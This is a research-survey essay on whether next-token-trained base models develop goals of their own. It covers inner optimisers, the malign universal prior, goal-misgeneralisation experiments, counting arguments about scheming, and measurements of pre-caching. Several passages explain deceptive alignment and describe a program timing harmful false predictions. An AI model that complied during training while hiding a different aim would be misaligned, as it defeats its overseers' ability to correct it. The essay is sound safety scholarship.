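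The 2019 paper is therefore more cautious than some later accounts of it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes three pressures that make inner optimisers "likely in capable systems", including that a search procedure can be described briefly and that search is useful for tasks that require planning. Hubinger and colleagues concentrated on reinforcement learning, offered theoretical considerations instead of examples, and wrote that the conditions were very poorly understood. They thought that the systems of their time did not produce dangerous inner optimisers and that it was unknown whether future ones would. Their conditions give reasons to look for search inside base models, but no estimate of how likely it is.

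### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 17 and 23 and multiplies them, but a model that has seen only "391" has to factor it to predict what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, factoring the product is far harder than the multiplication the writer did. Similarly, the writer of a scientific paper's results section reports what happened in an experiment, but predicting that section in full might require knowing the outcome beforehand.

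Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. A predictor has to work out which error a person will make, while the person just makes it. He compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character so well that she reproduces the character's slips, though she is less error-prone than the character and her mind need not work the same way. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models trained on it ended up thinking as humans do.

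One reader objected that Yudkowsky was asserting a strong claim but defending a weak one, because training a network to predict doesn't show that it works internally as a predictor rather than a simulator. Others pointed out that the lowest conceivable loss is a poor guide to what a particular network can achieve. No realistic model will factor products of enormous primes, however much that would lower the loss. These objections don't refute the claim that next-token training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and even some of the critics accept it.

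dxu and habryka, in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, discuss a limit on what this reward can teach. Human thinking develops through feedback over many steps, so people learn to avoid lines of thought that lead them astray. A model trained only on other people's text gets no feedback on its own mistakes as it writes, and may fall into the same trap every time. habryka still expected such a model to develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, such as memorising far more facts than any person.

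Yudkowsky's argument mainly supports the early steps of the case for objectives. It gives a reason to expect powerful general procedures, perhaps including search, and it separates the model's abilities from those of its characters. It doesn't show that the model has an aim. The actress analogy makes this easy to overlook, because a real actress has plans of her own offstage, and whether a base model has anything similar is the point in dispute.

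### Agents inside an idealised predictor

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a stranger argument in 2016. It concerns a predictor that considers every possible computer program. This is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a string of symbols *s* the weight

M(s) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that print s

To predict whether 0 or 1 follows 0101, one compares the weights of 01010 and 01011. Shorter programs contribute more to these weights, and a program's running time doesn't matter.

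Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, states the argument most fully. Suppose we want to predict what someone will type next. One correct program simulates that person and their surroundings. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and reads off the typing. A third simulates a different universe, with simpler laws, in which intelligent beings have evolved and are themselves simulating ours. Those beings may want to influence our universe. They could make their program predict correctly until somebody uses the Solomonoff prior for an important decision, and then change the output to suit themselves. The predictor would then give weight to a hypothesis that contains agents with aims, although nobody designed it to.

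Xu guesses that specifying such a universe and a rule for reading its output would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes, far less than the million or so bytes of observations that any successful program has to account for. But weights depend on absolute differences in length, so even a small difference matters. Xu argues that the beings can compensate by concentrating on the universes and decisions that matter to them. Rough guesses put this advantage at a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or only about 30 to 40 bits, so the program with the agents has to be nearly as short as its best rival.

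Bengio and colleagues answer Christiano by arguing that a theory with a hidden agenda has to be longer than one without. Xu replies that nobody has to write the agenda into the program, because the agents and their plans arise when the simulation runs. The two sides are considering different kinds of hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues propose a system in which theories consist of causal variables with sparse connections, so an agent would need extra description. In the Solomonoff prior, a short program can simulate a world full of agents.

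In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that a predictor can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If it gave such an agent a lot of weight in its predictions, it would also have to predict the harm the agent would do, and a safety check could act on that prediction. This reply depends on the predictor reporting its probabilities honestly.

Christiano's argument depends heavily on an idealised predictor that weighs all programs by length and can wait for any of them to finish. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that nobody can compute these weights, so no AI system could use them, and that they also change with the choice of machine that defines "length". A transformer is a single network that training has found through small local changes. Its fixed number of layers leaves no room to simulate a universe and wait for life to evolve.

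*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues further that the simulated beings can't compute the prior either, so they would have to study some practical approximation that people might use. A practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that must simulate whole galaxies before predicting anything is extremely slow. The beings would therefore have no influence over the method they could reason about, and they couldn't reason well enough about the ideal prior to exploit their influence over it. A commenter replied that manipulating a process doesn't require reproducing it, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of the government.

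*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. In the discussion below the post, one commenter describes a computable version of the prior that limits both the length and the running time of programs. Its total loss exceeds that of any efficient predictor in the set by at most that predictor's length in bits. Another commenter objected that a program with aims could predict well for as long as it liked and save its errors for when they helped. The bound allows this. If the efficient predictor is 1,000 bits long, the excess loss can reach 1,000 bits. Giving the truth a probability of only one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of loss, so the program could make roughly 100 confident, well-chosen false predictions.

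This shows that, even in theory, a program can score well overall and still make a few harmful errors. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a program. The commenter who offered the government example suggested the 2019 paper for the same worry about practical algorithms, and the paper's conditions are closer to how developers train real networks.

### From a chess search to a standing objective

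Suppose researchers found a search over chess moves inside a base model. The search would rank moves by the winning chances of the side to move. The model would give the results less weight when predicting games between beginners, and it wouldn't run the search when predicting a recipe. By the 2019 definition, this would be learned optimisation with a criterion that differs from the loss. Yet the model would have no preference about who wins, and nothing in its computation would consistently favour one outcome across texts.

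A standing objective would have to operate across unrelated texts and survive training even though it made predictions less accurate. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimiser doesn't require its objective to persist in this way, so even a clear case of one could have only local objectives.

Two of the ideas above might close this gap. First, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, machinery for modelling human goals could come to serve a goal of the model's own. Second, nearly all writers share some goals, such as staying alive, so a model that absorbed them might have them active while predicting a great many texts. But researchers would still have to show that such a goal influences the model's predictions of a weather table or a server log, where no writer's survival is at stake.

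Hubinger and colleagues also describe how a standing objective could survive training once it existed. In what they call deceptive alignment, an inner optimiser learns what training rewards and complies in order to serve a different aim. A language model of this kind would predict accurately throughout training, so its aim would add nothing to the loss. But it would have no reason to comply unless it already had an aim that extended beyond the current text. Deceptive alignment could therefore explain why training fails to remove a standing objective, but not how next-token prediction would produce one.

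## Whether goals can be read off the training objective or the behaviour

A base model's training loss and the text it writes are easy to inspect, but neither is enough to determine what aims the model has, if any. Networks with different aims can reach almost the same loss, and different aims can lead to the same text. This weakens both the argument that the model has no aims because its loss contains only prediction and the argument that it has some because its text looks purposeful.

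*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" already goes beyond describing its arithmetic, because people base that description on the task that training scored. The paper argues that the same kind of reasoning supports going a little further and describing the model as more than a predictor. Whichever description we use, we still don't know what the model aims at, if anything.

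### What the average loss can hide

Suppose a model predicts as well as it can, except that once in a billion tokens it pursues a goal of its own, and its loss at that token is 5 nats higher than it should be. This is a large error, since the model gave the actual next token only about 1/148 of the right probability, for example 0.6% instead of 90%. But it raises the average loss by only 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats.

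Nobody would see a difference of 5 billionths of a nat in a loss curve, because the loss on individual tokens varies from almost zero to ten nats or more. If its standard deviation is 2 nats, measuring the average loss that precisely takes about (2 / 5×10⁻⁹)² = 1.6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, which is thousands of times more text than developers train on.

Gradient descent, however, works on individual errors. In a run of ten trillion tokens, the model would depart from honest prediction ten thousand times, and each time the update would push against whatever caused the error. If the cause is a separate mechanism that is active only at those tokens, updates from other tokens wouldn't counteract this. So we can conclude from the tiny average that people wouldn't notice the aim, but not that training would leave it in place. Whether ten thousand small updates would remove it depends on their size and on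 how much of the mechanism also serves ordinary prediction.

Next-token training also leaves less room for stray aims than training on a sparse reward does. An agent that learns chess by playing may get only a single result, won or lost, for a game of forty moves. It could waste several moves on a pointless preference and still get the full reward if it won. A predictor gets a separate loss at every token, so it is penalised wherever a preference changes its probabilities. Because the text is so varied, a standing objective would also have to stay inactive in almost all of it to survive, and the network would then need a way to recognise the rare occasions to act on it.

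This is a good reason to expect a base model to have fewer stray aims than an agent trained on occasional rewards, at least in situations the training text covers.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The classic demonstrations that a good training score doesn't determine which goal a system learns come from reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

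Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as though it were pursuing a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals.

Details of the experiments show how little the reward determines. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable to find out whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two components trained together on the same reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and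 then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its reward had favoured colour over shape.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been useful as a means of opening chests, but it had become a goal in its own right.

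*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Its definition compares two parameter settings that both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Misgeneralisation counts as goal misgeneralisation if the model could do the intended task on the new data but competently does something else instead. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe them.

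Shah and colleagues give one example that uses a language model without any reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking the user for the values of the two unknowns. Gopher performed well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its misgeneralised goal as querying the user at least once.

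This example is ambiguous about what next-token training produces. The ten dialogues were in the prompt, so they didn't change Gopher's parameters. In all ten, the computer begins by asking a question, so it is reasonable to predict that it would do the same in an eleventh. Gopher failed at the task the researchers intended, but it may have done exactly what next-token training rewards.

Agents don't always learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes full of monsters, and it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin without such cases in its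 rewarded training. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right, then continued to learn on the changed levels without reward information. Changed levels without rewards can show that reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are different goals, but something in the algorithm must still make the agent favour the coin.

The logical point carries over to a base model, since any learning method can leave several functions that fit the training data and disagree elsewhere. The particular failures carry over less well because they depended on a perfect or very strong correlation in a narrow game, and a small share of exceptions weakened the first of them considerably. Human writing, by contrast, contains many exceptions to almost any simple rule.

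One regularity throughout the training text is that the model wrote almost none of it. The objectives "predict what the person who wrote this will write next" and "predict what will follow, given that a model wrote the last page" therefore lead to the same predictions in training, but to different ones as soon as the model starts writing.

A misgeneralised goal is also easier to spot in CoinRun than in a base model, because the coin is on the screen and anyone can see the agent run past it. When a base model continues a new prompt, there is no actual next token to compare its output with, so a misgeneralised goal can look the same as an accurate prediction of an odd text. Researchers can test a model on human text written after its training ended, but this covers only situations that people have written about. The game results also don't bear directly on inner optimisers. Langosco and colleagues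 state that goal misgeneralisation can occur without an inner optimiser and that their work doesn't demonstrate one.

### One behaviour, several goals

When researchers conclude that the CoinRun agent's goal is to go right, they assume that it is fairly good at achieving its goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its behaviour without some assumption of this kind.

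They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy

π = p(R)

and has to work out both *p* and *R* from it. Suppose a customer orders tea every morning in a café that also sells coffee. At least three pairs fit:

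- The customer values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and picks the option with the highest value.
- The customer values tea at −1 and coffee at 0, and picks the option with the lowest value.
- The customer values everything equally and has a fixed habit of ordering tea.

The same construction works for any policy. Let *R* give 1 to the action the policy chooses in each situation and 0 to every other action. The policy then exactly fits a perfectly rational agent with reward *R*, a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −*R*, and an agent that follows the policy whatever its reward. Since this third agent could have any reward function, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

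Further observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and the three descriptions still predict the same behaviour. In this respect the problem is worse than in CoinRun, where moving the coin was enough to separate two candidate goals, assuming the agent was competent.

The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. To test it, they measure the complexity *K* of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Take any pair (p, R) that fits the policy. A short extra instruction computes π = p(R), and another wraps the result as "always do π, value nothing". Hence

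K(always do π, value nothing) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where *c* is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. The description without a goal is thus never much more complex than the best description with one. Turning (p, R) into its anti-rational twin takes only two changes of sign, so simplicity can't tell a reward function from its opposite either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description of a human being we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than these degenerate ones. They support this with examples, such as that the description has to specify how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine.

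Simplicity is still useful once we have made an assumption about the planner. If we assume that an agent usually picks what it values more, we can rule out the explanation that the customer hates tea. A preference for simple reward functions can then favour "likes tea" over "likes tea on weekdays before 2031 and coffee afterwards". Such starting points are called normative assumptions, because observed behaviour alone cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and where that person is being irrational.

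A base model's policy is the set of next-token probabilities it would give in every context. One can describe the model as a network with no goal or as an agent that values writing exactly what it writes, and we can never tell from its output which description is correct.

Looking inside the network could provide more evidence about its goals, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. If some component computes a value for each option and a later one selects by that value, the description without a goal is a poor account of how the network works. "Choose the highest *R*" and "choose the lowest −*R*" can describe the same circuit, in which case the difference is mostly one of labelling.

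### Counting the goals that fit

Some people argue that a trained model probably has the wrong goal because so many goals fit the training data. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. In the post's example, a superintelligent system will end up somewhere in a vast space of possible goals, and only a tiny corner of that space is compatible with human survival.

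The best-known dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well now in order to gain power later. In a report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting it. The argument is that schemers can have many different ultimate goals and non-schemers only a few, so more of the possible models are schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that an argument of the same form would show that neural networks can't generalise at all.

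In practice, networks trained on enough photographs of cats and dogs label new ones well, because gradient descent doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit the training data. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label 20 new photographs, all compatible with perfect performance on the old ones, and only one is entirely correct. From this count alone, we would expect the network to almost certainly do badly.

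What the counting argument lacks is a weight for each goal:

P(g | the data) = w(g) / Σ w(g′), summed over all goals g′ that fit

Here *w(g)* is how readily training arrives at a network with goal *g*, which depends on the architecture, the starting point and the path of the updates. Suppose 999 stray goals and one intended goal fit the data. With equal weights, the chance of a stray goal is 99.9%. If the intended goal has a million times the weight of each stray one, the chance is about 0.1%. The count is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the weights. The researcher who writes as TurnTrout also criticized the prominent counting arguments for deceptive alignment, in a memo inspired by a draft of the Belrose and Pope essay.

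One reader objected to the comparison with overfitting, arguing that networks generalise well today partly because people spent years finding methods that make them do so. Before those methods existed, it would have been reasonable to expect failure, and nobody has comparable experience with scheming. The objection is fair, but it replaces the counting argument with a claim about which methods favour which results, and that claim needs its own evidence.

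CoinRun is a useful test because both camps can cite it. Countless goals fitted the training levels, including absurd ones such as going right until some particular level and then standing still. The agents learned one of the few simple goals, which weakens the counting argument. But it wasn't the goal the developers intended, so gradient descent's biases don't automatically favour intended goals. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback.

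In next-token training, a stray aim needs something extra that never reduces the loss, as in Bengio and colleagues' argument about hidden agendas. This gives the intended objective an advantage that the coin lacked. The stray aim should therefore get a low weight, unless most of the extra part already exists for another purpose, such as predicting characters with goals. The argument is plausible, but neither side of the dispute has measured these weights for a large language model.

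### Goals as good predictions

Everything so far assumes that there is a fact about the model's goal that its behaviour might not reveal. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind reject this assumption. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which discusses agents built from language models, attributes the view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On their account, having beliefs and desires means behaving in a way that can be understood as rational given them. Dennett wrote in 1981 that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

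Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider what interpretationism implies for language models. On this view, a system has attitudes such as desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well, and no particular internal structure has to correspond to them. They contrast a falling apple with somebody buying coffee. We could say that the apple wants to reach the ground, but gravity already predicts its fall, so the desire adds nothing. Knowing that somebody wants coffee, however, lets us predict that they will walk to the next café if the first is closed.

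Interpretationism avoids the puzzle about opposite reward functions by making one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. An interpreter looks for desires that make the behaviour rational, and so rules out the interpretation that the customer hates tea and always picks the worst option.

The view gives less definite results than one might expect when it is applied to actual systems. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether chatbots' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting certain goals. They answer tentatively and call the data "not decisive". Their examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which have all been trained beyond next-token prediction. A base model's outputs would probably be even less stable, because its apparent goals change with every prompt.

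Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that most philosophers don't accept interpretable behaviour as sufficient for belief. Chalmers therefore speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour is interpretable in the way that interpretationists require, which leaves open whether it has a real desire. Congdon finds this definition useful because, as a stipulation, it lets us discuss Claude's quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists without first settling what a desire is.

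Whether a language model has a goal depends on which system is meant, as well as on what "goal" means. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the quasi-agent a user talks to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Such an entity's quasi-desires could end with the conversation, and they would not be a standing objective of the model.

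"It predicts text" describes the behaviour of the base model as a whole across prompts far better than any desire about the world does. Adding that the model *wants* to predict text explains little more. The two descriptions would imply different behaviour only if the model steered towards text that is easier to predict.

Rare behaviour still counts, however. *AI Wellbeing* explains that interpretationists care about how a system is disposed to act, including in situations that haven't come up. A model that would pursue some aim once in a billion tokens has that disposition all along, even if nobody has seen it do so.

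People who prefer to look for desires inside the network still have to consider behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual method, in which researchers check whether an internal state does what a desire is supposed to do. Desires are supposed to influence action, among other things, so a state that never affected the output would be a poor candidate.

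### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. It defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal.

The calculation starts from a utility function *U*, which assigns a value to each outcome. The next step is to predict how an agent with this goal would behave at different levels of competence. For a single choice in situation *s*, the prediction is

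π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]), summed over all options d′

When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. Among all agents that get the same average utility, this one behaves as randomly as possible, so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. The score is the predictive accuracy at the best-fitting β, minus that of a uniform guess among the *n* options:

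MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one worth +1 and the other −1, and takes the better one 90% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 3, about 1.10, which predicts that same 90%. The average log-probability of the agent's choices is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a uniform guess. The agent's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. An agent that takes the better option 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always takes it scores 0.69, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.

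Multiplying all the utilities by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues used a related test, which compares how probable a path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of "devices", or policies without a goal. In their grid world, a policy that headed competently for the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent under this test, while a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07.

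Armstrong and Mindermann's sign problem also applies to MEG. An agent that takes the *worse* option 90% of the time scores 0.37 too, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by −1 for agents that do worse than chance, but this is again a convention for interpreting behaviour.

Applying the measure to a base model requires choosing which outcomes to score. MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on its own output text would not be very insightful. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's rational agent values doing exactly what it does. During training, the model's predictions don't affect outcomes in the world, so scoring it on those outcomes gives zero by definition.

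Even when the utility function is fixed in advance, an accurate predictor and a biased model can still get the same score. If people answer "yes" to a kind of question 90% of the time, a perfect predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and scores 0.37 nats on a utility function that rewards "yes". If people answer "yes" to another kind only half the time, a model biased toward the word might still give it 0.9, and it would also score 0.37. The loss does separate these models, because the second model's loss is about 0.51 nats per answer higher than a perfect predictor's. But this comparison requires knowing how people answer such questions, which nobody knows for a truly new kind of prompt.

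MEG also doesn't distinguish a goal of the model from a goal of the characters it writes. Suppose a base model writes half its texts as a blackmailer, who pushes for payment 90% of the time, and half as a victim, who does so 10% of the time. If we score the characters separately on whether money changes hands, each gets 0.37 nats, the blackmailer for payment and the victim against it. If we score them together with a single β, they get exactly 0, because the two tendencies cancel. Even a score that stayed above zero across very different texts could come from either a standing objective of the model or a wish that most human characters share, such as staying alive.

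Finally, because MEG is an average over the situations in which researchers observe the system, an aim that appears once in a billion tokens hardly changes it, as with the loss. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the distribution of situations and suggest that examining mechanisms could help. They hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, which would test for goals defined over what the network represents as well as what it writes.

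## Whether next-token loss rewards preparing for later tokens

Training on next-token loss can reward a computation that doesn't help predict the next token, if a later prediction uses it. Each prediction is scored against a single token, but training lowers the sum of these losses over a whole text, and a transformer can use what it computed at earlier positions to make later predictions.

### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

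Suppose the training text contains "37 × 54 = 1998". After "54" the next token is almost certainly "=", which takes no arithmetic to predict. The network could start the multiplication at that position and leave partial results in the residual stream. Attention heads at later positions could then read those results to help predict the digits of the product.

Training can produce this arrangement because backpropagation carries gradients back through attention to earlier positions. If the network gives the first digit of the answer a low probability, the gradient reaches everything that contributed to the error, including the values that attention brought over from "54". The update adjusts the parameters that computed those values so that the values would have made the correct digit more likely.

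Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient in a way that separates this effect from the ordinary one. They treat the network as if it had its own copy of the parameters at each position, θ₁ to θₙ, although the copies are in fact identical. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position *j*, the gradient of the total loss is

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all pairs with j ≥ i

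For three positions, the sum has six terms:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at 1 | ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ |
| Computation at 2 | none | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂ |
| Computation at 3 | none | none | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃ |

The diagonal terms improve each position's own prediction. The off-diagonal terms adjust the computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones, and they are the training signal for preparation. The remaining cells are empty because a later computation can't affect an earlier prediction.

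Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in Pythia-410M, a base model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The diagonal part was consistently larger, even though there are more off-diagonal terms (a text of 64 tokens has 2,016 of them and only 64 diagonal terms).

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* described these gradient paths in 2023 and argued from them that a model will give up some accuracy on the next token to predict later ones better. It also argued that on easy tokens the model will probably use most of its computation to prepare for later ones. The gradient paths make this possible, but they don't show how much of it happens in practice.

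### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Probes can partly predict tokens several positions ahead from a model's activations. Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but does help predict later ones. The multiplication that starts at "54" would be an example. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. To continue "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model has to retrieve "Paris", and the same information can help it predict a later sentence about the French capital.

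Only pre-caching depends on the off-diagonal terms, so the researchers removed them. In myopic training, the network runs as usual, with later positions reading earlier activations, but the gradient calculation treats those activations as constants. Training can still improve how a position reads from earlier ones, because the weights that do the reading belong to the later computation, but it can't change the earlier computation to make its results more useful to later positions. The researchers call the difference in loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one the myopia gap, and use it to measure how much pre-caching lowers the loss.

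They first tried this on an artificial task in which preparation should matter a great deal. At each position *n* the network receives a random number xₙ and a coin toss that comes up heads with probability *p*. On tails it only has to output xₙ. On heads it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The easy way to do this is to compute sin(10xₙ) at position *n*, even though it isn't useful there, and reuse it at the next ten positions. A network that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to compute ten at once from the raw numbers, which is very hard for the two-layer transformers in the experiment.

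With *p* equal to 1, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.0074, while myopic training reached 1.26, the same as always outputting zero. Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary network computed the sine early. After the first layer, they could recover sin(10xₙ) at position *n* but none of the sines from earlier positions. After the second layer, they could recover those too. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because the linear correlation between *x* and sin(10*x*) is below 10⁻²⁰ for these inputs.

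Ordinary training led the network to prepare for later tokens even when the preparation was rarely useful. With *p* at 0.01, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine. The network still learned to compute it, and its normalised loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 under myopic training.

Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture on products of numbers with up to eight digits. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, ordinary training reached 99% accuracy and myopic training 26%. They also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros, which carry no information and are trivial to predict but give the network more positions for computation. With longer padding, the ordinary network improved, while the myopic network fell from 39% to 5% on products of two five-digit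 numbers. Myopic training did not reward the network for doing arithmetic at the zeros, and the extra length probably made the relevant digits harder to attend to.

### How much pre-caching ordinary text produces

In natural language the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a text dataset. They report these losses, in nats per token:

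| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading the past activations of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the myopic model gave the actual next token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model, on a geometric average. Compared with a model that can't read earlier positions at all, the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context (1.93 of 2.05 nats). Most of the information useful at later positions was apparently already there because it had helped with an earlier prediction.

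The third model in the table helps test whether models sacrifice accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. It reads past activations from a frozen copy of the ordinary model, and its computation at each position is optimized only for that position's prediction, so it benefits from any preparation without having to prepare anything itself. This improved the loss by only 0.02 nats, so the ordinary model was giving up very little accuracy on the next token, on average. The trade-off could still be large at a few positions.

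The gap between myopic and ordinary training may be larger in bigger models. Wu and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 10 million sequences from the Pile, a large text collection. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for GPT-2. All the Pythia runs started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints, because 10 million short sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch. Myopic training had to alter networks that may already have relied on prepared information, so some of the gap could reflect that disruption. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, too short to show preparation over a page or a chapter. The trend is evidence that scale matters, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate the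 gap for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Features with no immediate use

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, extend this analysis from whole models to individual features. They ask why a network would represent a feature at a position where the best possible next-token prediction doesn't require it. Besides pre-caching, they identify circuit sharing, a mechanism that Wu and colleagues had not analysed. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature that is useful at some positions, it also computes that feature at positions where it has no use.

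To separate these causes, they pick one layer and one position *i* and look at the activation *r* there. Let Lⱼ be the loss for the token after position *j*, and let Lⱼ* be the same loss with *r* treated as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it. The gradient then splits into

- direct: ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*
- pre-cached: Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), summed over all later positions *j*
- shared: Σ ∇Lⱼ*, summed over all positions *j*

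The full gradient is the sum of three parts. The direct part improves the next prediction through *r*, the pre-cached part improves later predictions through *r*, and the shared part reaches the parameters by paths that do not pass through *r*.

Rofin and colleagues train a network, fit probes to find its features, and then repeat the training run with the same random seed and data order. At each step of the second run, they measure how far each part of the gradient moves a feature towards its final form.

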